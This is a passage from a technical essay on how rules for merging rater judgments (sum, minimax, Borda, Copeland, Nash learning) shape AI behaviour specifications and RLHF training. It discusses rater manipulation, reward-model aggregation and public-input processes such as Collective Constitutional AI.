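Suppose all 100 members of a panel want 1111, but each has a 1% chance of reading the scale backwards. The chance that at least one misreads it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If one member does, the minimax rule removes two permissions that everybody wanted. The sum rule's result would change only if at least 50 people made the same mistake.

Smaller mistakes can matter as well. Suppose nine raters judge 1111. If a tenth gets one clause wrong, the leximax-distance rule still returns 1111. If the tenth gets two wrong and submits 0011, the rule returns 0111 and 1011, each of which rejects a clause that the other nine accept. On a list of 40 independent clauses, a rater who ticks boxes at random will disagree with an otherwise unanimous panel on about 20, and the minimax result will differ from the others' judgment on about ten.

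Sampling causes the same instability when the dissent is real. If 1% of a population judges 0000 and the rest 1111, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including no dissenters. Two developers who each applied the minimax rule to their own random sample of 100 from this population would get different results 46% of the time.

A sample of 299 would be enough for a 95% chance of including at least one dissenter, but it would also include more people who misread the form. A larger sample therefore makes the minimax result more stable, but no more likely to be a response to anyone's real view.

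### Exaggeration

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever bring the result closer to their true judgment by misreporting it.

Suppose six clauses cover increasingly sensitive kinds of drug information, and the developer can offer only four tiers: 000000, 110000, 111000 and 111111. Two raters judge 000000 and a third judges 111000. The third rater can report this honestly or claim to want 111111:

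| Specification | Worst distance, honest report | Total, honest report | Worst distance, exaggerated report | Total, exaggerated report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000000 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 110000 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 111000 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 111111 | 6 | 15 | 6 | 12 |

The minimax and equity rules both return 110000 if the third rater is honest and 111000 if not, so the rater gets exactly what they wanted by asking for more than that. The sum rule returns 000000 either way. Botan and colleagues use these four specifications to prove that no strategyproof rule can have either the maximin property or the equity property.

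The exaggeration would work just as well against 999 strict raters as against two, because extra copies of a judgment don't change the worst distance. The third rater needs only a rough idea of the most extreme opposing view to choose a report that puts the midpoint where they want it.

A rater can shift a numerical limit set by the minimax rule by exaggerating. In the earlier example, five raters would accept at most 1, 1, 2, 2 and 10 harmful answers per million, and the rule set the limit at the midpoint, 5.5. If the last rater had said 19, the midpoint would have been 10, that rater's true limit. Dietrich and List point out that the average can be manipulated in the same way. Here, the last rater would have to say 44 to raise it to 10. Nothing that rater could say would move the median above 2. If people at both ends exaggerate, the midpoint depends on where the scale stops. Nobody can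 ask for fewer than zero harmful answers, so the permissive side has more room to exaggerate.

Exaggerating is riskier when clauses are independent. Suppose one rater judges 0000 and another judges 1100. The minimax rule returns 1000 and 0100, each of which differs from the second rater's judgment on one clause. If the second rater claims to want 1111, the rule returns all six specifications with two permissions. One is 1100, but another is 0011, which contradicts the rater's true judgment on every clause. If the developer chooses among the six at random, the result will differ from that judgment on two clauses on average, instead of one. Raters can still manipulate minimax in other cases with independent clauses, as Brams and colleagues showed for committee elections.

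Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2011), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, find egalitarian rules such as leximax more sensitive to manipulation than majority rules. Egalitarian rules favour results close to every participant's report, so a small change in one report can greatly change the result. Under majority rules, a report far from the rest often has no effect. Everaere and colleagues also expect manipulation to be a greater problem when the participants are sophisticated artificial agents, which can work out a useful lie faster than people can. This concern probably also applies to a developer that uses AI models as raters, or whose human raters use them to fill in the form.

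### Lies that do not pay

The minimax rule does resist two cruder tactics. According to Botan and colleagues, a rater can never get a better result by abstaining, a property known as participation. A rater also can't gain by reversing every answer, a property they call antipodal strategyproofness.

The minimax rule satisfies participation, meaning that a rater doesn't gain by abstaining. Suppose Ann would prefer the result without her, S′, to the result with her, S. Because the rule chose S′ without her, the largest distance from S′ to any other rater is no greater than the largest distance from S. Ann is also closer to S′, so the same holds when she is included, and the rule would have returned S′ as well. Botan and colleagues work through the remaining cases and find that her absence can't remove S from the results or add S′ to them.

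The theorem is stated for every rule with the maximin property, but the proof appears to assume that the rule returns all tied results. The theorem can fail for a rule that breaks ties inconsistently. With the judgments 000000, 111111 and 111000 on six independent clauses, 111000 and 110100 both have the smallest possible worst distance. A rule with the maximin property could return 110100 when the third rater takes part and 111000 when that rater abstains, so the third rater would do better to abstain. The theorem therefore safely applies to MaxHam, the minimax rule that returns all tied results, but not to every rule with the maximin property. A developer who has to publish one specification can keep both guarantees by breaking ties with a fixed order of preference, announced in advance.

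The sum, power-sum and leximax-distance rules also resist both tactics. Under each rule, adding a rater's honest judgment can only raise a specification relative to those the rater likes less.

A rater can manipulate the equity rule, even by reversing every answer. Suppose the feasible specifications are 00000, 10000, 00110, 01110 and 11111, and two raters' true judgments are 00000 and 01110. If both report truthfully, the rule returns 00110, at distances 2 and 1 from their judgments. If the first rater instead reports 11111, the rule returns 10000. This is at distance 4 from both reports but only 1 from the first rater's true judgment. A developer who worries about strategic raters has another reason to avoid this rule.

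### When the sum rule can be manipulated

When clauses are independent, the sum rule amounts to a majority vote on each clause, and *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* lists majority voting among the strategyproof procedures. A rater who answers dishonestly on a clause can only help the side they oppose on that clause, and their answer doesn't affect any other clause.

Links make manipulation possible. Suppose the developer can offer the four permissions only as one of three packages, and seven raters judge them as follows:

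| Package | Supporters | Total distance | Total if one 1101 supporter reports 1110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 1110 | 2 | 13 | 11 |
| 1101 | 2 | 13 | 15 |

If everyone is honest, the sum rule returns 0000. A supporter of 1101 who reports 1110 instead makes 1110 win, and the result then differs from their real choice on two clauses rather than three. Voters do the same when they abandon a favourite who has no chance and vote for an acceptable candidate who can win.

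This tactic works only because the totals are close. Unlike the exaggeration that changed the minimax rule's result, it requires fairly detailed knowledge of the other judgments, and a single rater on a large panel will rarely be able to use it.

Everaere and colleagues' 2011 results show that whether raters can manipulate the sum rule also depends on their aims. If raters must answer every clause and care only about whether the rule chooses their exact judgment, they can't manipulate it. A false report raises the true judgment's total distance by the distance between the two, and it can't raise any other specification's total by more. In the three-package example, the strategic rater never gets 1101 and gains only because they care about how close the result is to their judgment.

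The protection disappears if raters may leave questions open. In an example from the same paper, three friends plan a holiday. Marie would accept staying at home, a short trip to the mountains, or a long holiday with both seaside and mountains. The sum rule returns the first two and a long holiday at the seaside only, which she doesn't want. If she hides her willingness to take the long combined holiday, the rule returns only the two results she accepts. Raters can therefore gain by pretending to have firmer views than they do. Everaere and colleagues prove that pretending to be more open-minded never helps under any of the distance-based rules they consider, by their three main measures of satisfaction.

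Switching to another rule would not entirely remove the risk of manipulation. Dietrich and List prove that a non-manipulable rule must decide each clause independently, and their consistency theorem implies that no reasonable rule can do this for linked clauses without risking contradictions. They add that raters may not use every opportunity to manipulate, because they may know too little about the other raters or care about telling the truth.

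Botan and Endriss (2020), in *Majority-Strategyproofness in Judgment Aggregation*, propose a more limited standard, which requires that nobody can gain by misreporting when the majority specification is feasible under either the honest judgments or those the manipulator is trying to bring about. They prove that the sum rule meets this standard. In the example with three packages, the standard does not apply because the majority specification is 1100 before and after the lie, and 1100 isn't one of the packages. A developer can easily check whether the reported majority specification is feasible, and if it is, no single rater has gained by lying about their judgment.

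Misreporting is harder to prevent when raters act as a group. *Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation*, by Botan, Novaro and Endriss, introduces the study of raters who misreport together to reduce their disagreement with the outcome. They can do this in cases of Anscombe's paradox, such as the earlier example with judgments 100, 010, 001, 111 and 111. The first three raters all prefer 000 to the sum rule's result, 111, and can get it by all reporting 000. Two raters could not do this with independent clauses, because they have no reason to lie about a clause they agree on, and changing the result on any other clause helps one as much as it hurts the other. Three annotators in a chat group could, so a developer using the sum rule may want to keep raters from coordinating their answers, even if it lets them discuss the clauses.

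### Screening and weighting

To screen out careless raters, the developer can repeat some clauses in reversed wording and drop anyone whose answers conflict. A person who answers at random passes five such checks with probability 1/32. If 50 of 1,000 raters answer at random, one or two will probably get through, which hardly affects the sum rule but may be enough to change the minimax result. Ten checks would catch nearly all of them. But a careful rater with a 2% chance of slipping on each check would fail at least one of the ten 18% of the time, so a strict screen also removes many honest answers.

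A developer can instead keep every rater and give more weight to the more reliable ones. If errors are independent, the maximum-likelihood weight for a rater with error rate e is the natural logarithm of (1 − e)/e. This is 2.20 for an error rate of 10% and 0.85 for 30%, so one rater at 10% outweighs two at 30% but not three. Giving raters equal weights is also a judgment about their reliability. *Merging with unknown reliability* (2021) compares equal weights to the principle of indifference in probability, which treats possibilities as equally likely when no information separates them.

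The formula is risky if the developer estimates reliability by agreement with the majority. This is the easiest measure, but it would give the tenth rater an error rate of 100%, and the formula would then count that rater's objections as votes for the other side. A safer method is to test raters with factual questions, such as whether a clause would permit the assistant to answer a particular request. A rater who answers correctly has understood the clause but may still reject it.

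### Trimming outliers

Trimming means ignoring a fixed share of the most distant judgments. For example, the developer could set aside the 5% of judgments farthest from each candidate specification, then choose the candidate whose largest remaining distance is smallest. If 99 raters submit 1111 and one disagrees, this rule returns 1111.

Ignoring an outlying judgment can also help a large minority. In the earlier example with groups of 60, 39 and one raters, the 39 lost two clauses that they and the 60 both accepted, because of the single outlier. If the developer ignores the outlier's judgment, the leximax-distance rule returns 111111, and the 39 lose only the clause on which they disagree with the 60.

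But trimming introduces a cutoff that is as sensitive to one person as the minimax rule was. If the developer ignores 5 judgments out of 100, five raters who oppose all four permissions don't get any of them refused, but six get two refused. Trimming also removes the least satisfied raters, whatever their reasons, which defeats the purpose of the minimax rule if the developer chose it to protect them.

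A power sum with p = 2 avoids the cutoff, because a minority's share of the clauses grows with its share of the panel. It still rewards some exaggeration. With the four tiers of drug information, 000000 and 110000 tie if the third rater is honest, but 110000 wins outright if that rater claims to want 111111.

### Applying minimax to groups

The developer can also use the sum rule within each stakeholder group and then apply the minimax rule to the groups' results, much as some AI training methods protect the worst-off group instead of the worst-off person. One careless or dishonest member of a large group can then change the group's result only if the group is nearly evenly divided. Sampling is also less of a problem, because the developer can recruit enough people from each group to get a stable result.

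Grouping raters disadvantages minorities within each group. Suppose doctors, patients and carers each have 100 seats, and in each group 60 people judge 1111 and 40 judge 0000. All three groups submit 1111, so the 120 dissenters have no effect on the result. If the developer had put all 120 in a group of their own, they would have got two of the four permissions removed. Similarly, when nine raters disagree with a tenth, the tenth rater's influence depends entirely on whether they count as a separate group. Whoever draws the group boundaries therefore has much of the power that individual raters have lost. A group that has few members or sends a single delegate can also exaggerate as easily as an individual.

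### Asking the person

For a small panel, the best remedy may be to talk to the outlier. This is practical under the minimax rule because only a few judgments decide the result. The developer can rerun the rule without each rater in turn and contact anyone whose removal changes the outcome. In the ten-rater example, that is only the tenth rater, who can correct an answer based on a misread form or explain a real objection.

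Removing one rater at a time would miss a mistake that two raters share, because removing either one would leave the result unchanged. The developer can find such pairs by grouping identical or similar judgments and removing one group at a time. Exaggeration is harder to detect, because someone who overstated their view on the form has the same reason to overstate it in a conversation.

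## Which rule do current AI training methods apply?

So far, the developer has collected judgments on written clauses and chosen a rule for merging them. But much of a language model's behaviour comes from training in which raters compare pairs of responses and the training method merges their answers. That method also applies a merging rule, which the developer may never have chosen. A developer who used the minimax rule to write a specification could therefore train the model with a rule that favours the majority.

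### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, the developer uses the raters' choices to fit a reward model, typically a neural network that scores each response, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(y) is the score of response y, the probability that a rater prefers y to another response z is

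1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' answers most probable.

This approach treats raters as interchangeable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that it treats conflicting answers as noisy observations of a single truth, although they may come from a real difference in values. The sum rule also gave the best estimate when raters differed only by mistake, but Bradley–Terry fitting merges the answers differently.

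### The Borda rule

Halpern and colleagues survey work on which voting rule the fitted scores follow. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response, the scores rank responses by Borda count. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The rankings match because, at the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

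Suppose a user asks for harm-reduction advice about a drug. Response A gives plain advice, B gives the same advice with long warnings, and C refuses. Three raters rank them ABC. Two raters, who think plain advice is worse than none, rank them BCA. The table shows how many raters prefer the response in each row to the one in each column:

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
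| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest Borda score. If raters compare every pair equally often and C's score is set at 0, the fitted scores are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The reward model then predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

Later training can magnify a small lead like this. RLHF penalises the language model for drifting from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, it multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how closely the model follows the scores. If the original model gave A and B equally often, B would become 1.4 times as likely as A at β = 1 and 21 times as likely at β = 10.

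The Borda rule, which lacks majority preservation, works here as a compromise between the sum and minimax rules, which measure the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they order differently:

| Share of raters who rank BCA | Sum rule | Borda | Minimax rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ABC | ABC | BAC |
| 40% | ABC | BAC | BAC |
| 60% | BCA | BAC | BAC |
| 90% | BCA | BCA | BAC |

The Borda rule gives the compromise ranking BAC when the smaller group has more than a third of the raters, and otherwise gives the larger group's ranking. Unlike the minimax rule, it gives one rater in a thousand almost no influence.

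This resemblance arises because, for full rankings, Borda is itself a sum rule with a different distance. That distance is the sum of the squares of the number of places each response moves between two rankings. The ranking with the smallest total distance over all raters is the Borda ranking, because expanding the squares leaves only one term that depends on the result, and that term makes the total smallest when responses are ordered from highest to lowest Borda score. With three raters against two, ABC has a total of 12 and BAC a total of 10. ABC has the larger total because it puts A two places away from where two of the raters rank it, and squaring gives larger moves more weight.

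Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, but it still follows the Borda rule, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They consider this a fault because it can promote mediocre responses. In one of their examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. DPO favours medium summaries, although long and short ones both give higher average satisfaction. Whether this is a fault depends on the aim, since someone who wanted to avoid strong dissatisfaction might well choose medium summaries too.

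### What the sample of responses changes

The sum rule's result depended on how the drafter divided the subject into clauses. Borda scores similarly depend on which responses the developer shows the raters. Suppose nine raters rank the three responses to the drug question ABC and one ranks them BCA. If the sample contains k differently worded versions of C, the refusal, A wins 9 + 9k comparisons and B wins 1 + 10k. With one refusal, A leads by 18 to 11. With nine, B leads by 91 to 90, although nine of the ten raters prefer A to B.

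Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in survey data. The Pew Research Center asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues treated the options as responses and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each one. The Borda rule put the third option first, although it was only each group's second or third preference. A moderate change in how often each option served as the alternative put a different option first. More data does not remove this effect, because the Borda score is defined using those frequencies.

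Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. The developer has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as neighbours, much as with Berriaud's weights for near-identical items.

### The Copeland rule

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers first take a majority vote on each pair of responses and train only on the winners. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win. In the drug example, A wins two votes, B one and C none, so the ranking is ABC.

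With an odd number of raters, this step restores majority preservation for rankings. If the majorities form a consistent ranking, the top response wins every vote, the next wins all but one, and so on, so Copeland returns that ranking, as the sum rule does. But the majority vote discards the margins, so a three-to-two vote counts as much as a unanimous one. This leaves Copeland with little information for ranking the responses when the majorities conflict.

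An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows the difference. Of 23 voters ranking options A, B and C, 4 choose the order ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. The majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B 12 to 11, B beating C 13 to 10, and C beating A 15 to 8.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Borda | CBA |
| Copeland | Three-way tie |
| Sum rule | BCA |
| Minimax rule | CAB |

The sum rule overturns the narrowest majority, which prefers A to B. The minimax rule returns CAB because it is the only ranking that no voter disagrees with on all three pairs. Borda and minimax both put C first, although 13 of the 23 voters prefer B to C.

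Like the sum rule, Borda and Copeland count every rater equally and ignore whether the same people keep losing. But they merge preferences between answers, whereas a sum rule on clauses merges judgments about the clauses themselves. A rater's preference for one answer about drugs over another doesn't show which clause the rater would accept, and its effect on other prompts depends on how the reward model generalises.

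### Overruling a unanimous preference

A reward model must score responses that no rater has seen, so it computes each score from features of the response instead of storing it. The simplest version, the linear reward model, uses a weighted sum of the features. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and others that such a model can rank response A above response B even when every rater prefers B.

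A small example with two features, detail and politeness, shows how this can happen. Five raters compare all pairs of four responses. Three of them always prefer more detail and two always prefer less. When two responses are equally detailed, all five prefer the politer one. The fitted scores are:

| Response | Detail | Politeness | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 1 | −0.01 |
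| Y | 1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Z | 4 | 40 | 0.50 |

All five raters prefer X to W, but the model scores W higher. Three of the five raters prefer Z to Y, and three prefer Y to W. Such narrow majorities fit only modest gaps between the scores. If detail alone counted, Z would score about 0.92, four times as much as Y, which is too high. The fitted model therefore gives politeness a small negative weight, which lowers Z to 0.50 but also puts X below W. The comparison between X and W does little to prevent this because the two differ by only one point of politeness.

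With written clauses, the sum and minimax rules could drop a unanimous answer only when logical links prevented them from keeping it. A reward model's shared weights have the same effect, although nobody intended it. Halpern and colleagues treat the linear model as a convenient special case, since developers often train the features as well as the weights, but they report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer models. These proofs show that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens in practice.

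### What one comparison per rater can't reveal

Developers usually store comparisons without recording who made them. The sum rule doesn't require that information, because a specification's total distance depends only on how many raters accept each clause. A developer could ask each rater about a single clause, record no names, and still find the sum rule's result from a large enough sample.

The minimax rule needs to know which answers belong together. Suppose two clauses cover profanity and political persuasion, and consider two populations:

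| | Half the raters judge | The other half judge | Acceptance of each clause | Minimax rule returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 11 | 00 | 50% | 10 and 01 |
| Second population | 10 | 01 | 50% | 11 and 00 |

If each rater gives one anonymous answer, both populations produce the same data, but the fair compromises for one are the worst possible choices for the other. A developer with only these data can't apply the minimax rule, however many raters take part.

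Comparisons between responses can also lack the information an egalitarian developer needs. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers a population in which half the raters have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. Every comparison then splits evenly, whatever the two halves disagree about. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) explains that a response that avoids the dispute leaves everybody neutral, while one that takes a side delights half the raters and upsets the rest, even though average satisfaction is the same. An egalitarian developer would choose the response that avoids the dispute, but the data don't show which one that is.

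An even split may also mean that raters had no preference and picked at random because the form required an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies how well the data can distinguish such random choices from lasting differences between people.

A second answer from each rater would distinguish the two populations above, because everyone in the first gives the same answer to both clauses and everyone in the second gives a different answer to each. Ge and colleagues prove that, in their model, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, given enough raters. One comparison is also enough if raters say whether their preference is strong. The developer could then choose the response that maximises average satisfaction minus a penalty for variation in satisfaction.

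Their proof assumes that each rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of a response's features and that the developer can find pairs of responses that differ in any desired direction. Lists of clauses don't have this structure, and asking each rater about only two clauses doesn't always provide enough information to apply the minimax rule. Suppose the raters in one population are split equally among the judgments 000, 011, 101 and 110 on three clauses, and those in another are split equally among 111, 100, 010 and 001. For any two clauses, all four combinations of answers are equally common in both populations, so two answers per rater can't distinguish them. But the minimax rule gives different results for the two populations, returning in each case the four judgments that the raters hold. A developer who wants to apply the minimax rule to clauses should therefore ask every rater about every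 clause.

Asking raters to choose among three responses also reveals more about their preferences than asking them to choose between two. Suppose the responses are strict, moderate and permissive. If half the raters want the strictest available and half want the most permissive, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all the raters were indifferent. When all three are on offer, nobody in the divided population picks the moderate one, while a third of the indifferent population does. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier econometrics theorem to show that, under mild conditions, one such choice per rater can identify the distribution of preferences. The MIT News article *When it comes to predicting people's preferences, it pays to consider "the power of three"* reports a similar proof about rankings of three alternatives.

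Ge and colleagues prove that single comparisons can identify the response with the highest average satisfaction, while Halpern and colleagues say that in general they can't. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. If 60 raters slightly prefer one response and 40 strongly prefer another, a vote of 60 to 40 doesn't show that the second has the higher average. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about many different pairs and assuming that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength. That assumption seems doubtful for real raters, some of whom care much more than others about what an assistant says.

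### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the average with an objective taken from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory. The method fits a separate reward model for each group of people, then trains one language model to maximise the average reward of the group where it is lowest, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. This is close to using the sum rule within each group and the minimax rule between groups.

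The majority's loss follows the same pattern as before. Suppose two groups want opposite responses, and each gets a reward of 1 for its favourite and 0 for the other. A model that maximises the average reward always gives the larger group's favourite. A model that maximises the worst-off group's reward gives each response half the time. If the groups are 90% and 10% of users, switching from the first model to the second lowers the average reward from 0.9 to 0.5. The larger group's own reward falls from 1 to 0.5, and it would fall by the same amount if the smaller group were only 0.1% of users.

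In the same year, Ramesh and colleagues proposed group-robust preference optimisation, which minimises the largest training loss of any group. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a group's choices, not how dissatisfied the group is. If a group's members split 90 to 10 on each comparison, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.33, and if they split evenly, it is 0.69. The method may therefore concentrate on a group because its members disagree with each other, even though no model could predict their choices better.

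Shirali and colleagues have a more basic objection to maximising the lowest reward. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to all of one group's rewards leaves its choices unchanged. It can still change which group counts as worst off:

| | Response X | Response Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for group 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Reward for group 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Lowest reward | 2 | 3 |
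| Reward for group 2 with 10 added | 12 | 13 |
| Lowest reward after the addition | 10 | 6 |

The objective favours Y before the addition and X after it, although no comparison has changed. Shirali and colleagues prove that, among rules that score each response using just the groups' rewards for it, only weighted sums avoid this problem, so they recommend the average.

Chidambaram and colleagues avoid the objection by minimising the largest regret, which is the gap between the reward a group gets and the reward it would get from a model trained for that group alone. Here X gives regrets of 0 and 1, and Y gives regrets of 4 and 0, so X is better whatever constant one adds. Regret is also the closer equivalent of Hamming distance, which is 0 when the specification matches a rater's own judgment. Comparing regrets still assumes that a unit of reward means the same for every group. The Bradley–Terry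 formula sets that unit by how consistently people answer, so a group that answers erratically will seem to care less.

Their method doesn't require the groups to be known in advance. It starts with several copies of a language model and estimates how likely each rater is to belong with each copy from how well the copy predicts the rater's choices. It then retrains each copy, giving most weight to the raters who probably belong with it, and repeats both steps. To combine the copies into one model, it trains on everyone's comparisons and keeps increasing the weight of the groups with the largest regret. With a learning rate of 1, a group with a regret of 2 would get 88% of the weight and a group with no regret 12%.

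Later work examines other points where training merges the groups' preferences. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares ways for a central server to combine the scores that each group separately gives the model's responses. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) judges each response against the rewards typical of the preference group it is meant for. This prevents one group's reward scale from outweighing another's, but it doesn't prioritize the worst-off group.

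All these methods assume that disagreement partly follows group lines. Halpern and colleagues cite several studies showing that people from different backgrounds and cultures often disagree about what counts as correct behaviour.

### Nash learning and its rivals

Nash learning from human feedback also has a maximin objective, but it is easy to misread. A policy is a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Nash learning chooses the policy π that does best against its strongest rival π′:

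maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Here P(π beats π′) is the probability that a random rater prefers a response from π to one from π′. The minimum is over rival policies, so the worst case is the rival that π is least likely to beat, not the least satisfied person.

Halpern and colleagues note that if nothing ties the model to its original behaviour, Nash learning gives a probability of 100% to any response that a majority of raters prefer to each alternative. In the example of nine raters against one, it would therefore always choose 1111, which beats every other specification by nine votes to one, and the tenth rater would lose all four clauses. In the drug example, it would always give response A, which three of the five raters prefer to each alternative.

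Nash learning differs most from the other rules when majority preferences form a cycle. For the 23 voters, it chooses A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11, although both Borda and minimax rank C first. Against this mix, no option can expect to win more votes than it loses.

The main argument for Nash learning concerns average satisfaction. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang studied how far a method that uses one comparison per rater can fall short of the best possible average. Their bounds depend on a number η, which is larger when raters more reliably pick the response they like better. For large η, Nash learning falls short by a factor of about η/2 at worst, and no other method has a better guarantee. The worst-case factor for Bradley–Terry training is at least about η. Nash learning's guarantee is still weak, since at η = 10 it could deliver as little as about a fifth of the best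 possible average satisfaction. Its aim is closer to the sum rule than to the minimax rule.

### Different answers for different groups

A guarantee about the average doesn't protect any particular group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list at once, including groups that overlap, by letting the model respond differently to different users. During training, their method keeps a separate set of response probabilities for each group. When a user belongs to several groups, it mixes those groups' probabilities and updates all of them after the user's single comparison. Adding groups to the list requires little extra data, but halving a group's size roughly doubles the total number of raters needed.

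They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home, as well as one group containing everyone. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The measure was distortion, which compares the satisfaction a group would get from the best single mix of responses with the satisfaction it actually gets. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-off group, where 1 means that the group does as well as it would under that mix:

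| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Brodkey and colleagues' method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same method with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probabilities, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, both methods that served everyone the same mix raised average satisfaction above the untrained level but lowered it for several subgroups, including the worst-off one. When the mix could vary, every group did better than under either of those methods. The evidence about AI behaviour is thin, because people rated only coffee and a language model rated the answers. The researchers also chose the coffee groups partly by judgment, after some exposure to the data.

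This method, like separate agreements for separate groups, suits defaults but not hard rules. It also doesn't help when a person's group doesn't predict what they want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that in that case no method can improve on the worst-case factor that Nash learning achieves. Halpern and colleagues add that fitting a model to each user may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

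## How have written specifications been drawn from public and stakeholder input?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked roughly a thousand members of the public how AI models should behave, and used the answers to write or revise a written specification. Both companies had to decide how to handle disagreement, though neither set out to apply the sum rule or the minimax rule.

### Collective Constitutional AI

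In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to influence technology, asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the organisers sought a roughly representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own through Polis, an open-source platform for voting on short statements. They therefore judged clauses directly, as the theory of merging assumes.

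Unlike the raters in that theory, Polis users don't vote on every statement. The software looks for groups of people who vote alike, then gives each statement a consensus score. For each group, it takes the share of voters who agree, after adding one imaginary vote on each side, and it multiplies the results:

score = (A₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(N₂ + 2) × …

N₁ is the number of people in group one who voted on the statement, and A₁ is the number who agreed with it. The imaginary votes stop a statement from getting an extreme score after only two or three votes.

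In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) turned the high-scoring statements into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on principles Anthropic had written. The publicly sourced model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that participants agreed with the company's own constitution in some areas and had different preferences in others.

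### Is the Polis score majority rule?

One objection to this procedure is that a text made of widely approved statements is just majority rule. Whether that is fair depends on the groups. Suppose Polis divides 1,000 people into groups of 900 and 100, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Agreement among the 900 | Agreement among the 100 | Overall agreement | Score with two groups | Score with everyone in one group |
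|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 | 0.70 |

With two groups, Y scores higher although more people accept X. The score is a version of the Nash product, with groups in place of individuals, and it gives the 100 as much influence as the 900. With a single group, the ranking depends only on overall agreement, and the objection is correct. So a minority gets this protection only if its members vote alike on enough statements for Polis to cluster them together. People who differ from everyone else only about drug advice would probably be scattered among the other groups and outvoted in each.

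This protection also differs from the minimax rule's. Suppose the 900 want all four permissions from the earlier example and the 100 want none. A statement granting one of the permissions scores about 0.01, and a statement forbidding the same thing scores about 0.001. Any cutoff high enough to be useful excludes both, so the minority keeps the four permissions out of the constitution without getting any of its own clauses in.

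If the specification omits a clause, the model still has to give the drug advice or withhold it when somebody asks. Its other principles, or whatever it learned elsewhere in training, will then determine which it does.

Scoring each statement separately also ignores the logical links between them. In the nurse's case, three statements each have two-thirds support but contradict one another. If Polis put all the raters in one group, the three statements would have equal scores, and a cutoff below two thirds would admit all of them. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, criticise the process more generally for providing no formal guarantees and not using established results from social choice.

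### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI gathered public input less directly, without having participants read its Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer may be subjective, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the responses to reflect different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o.

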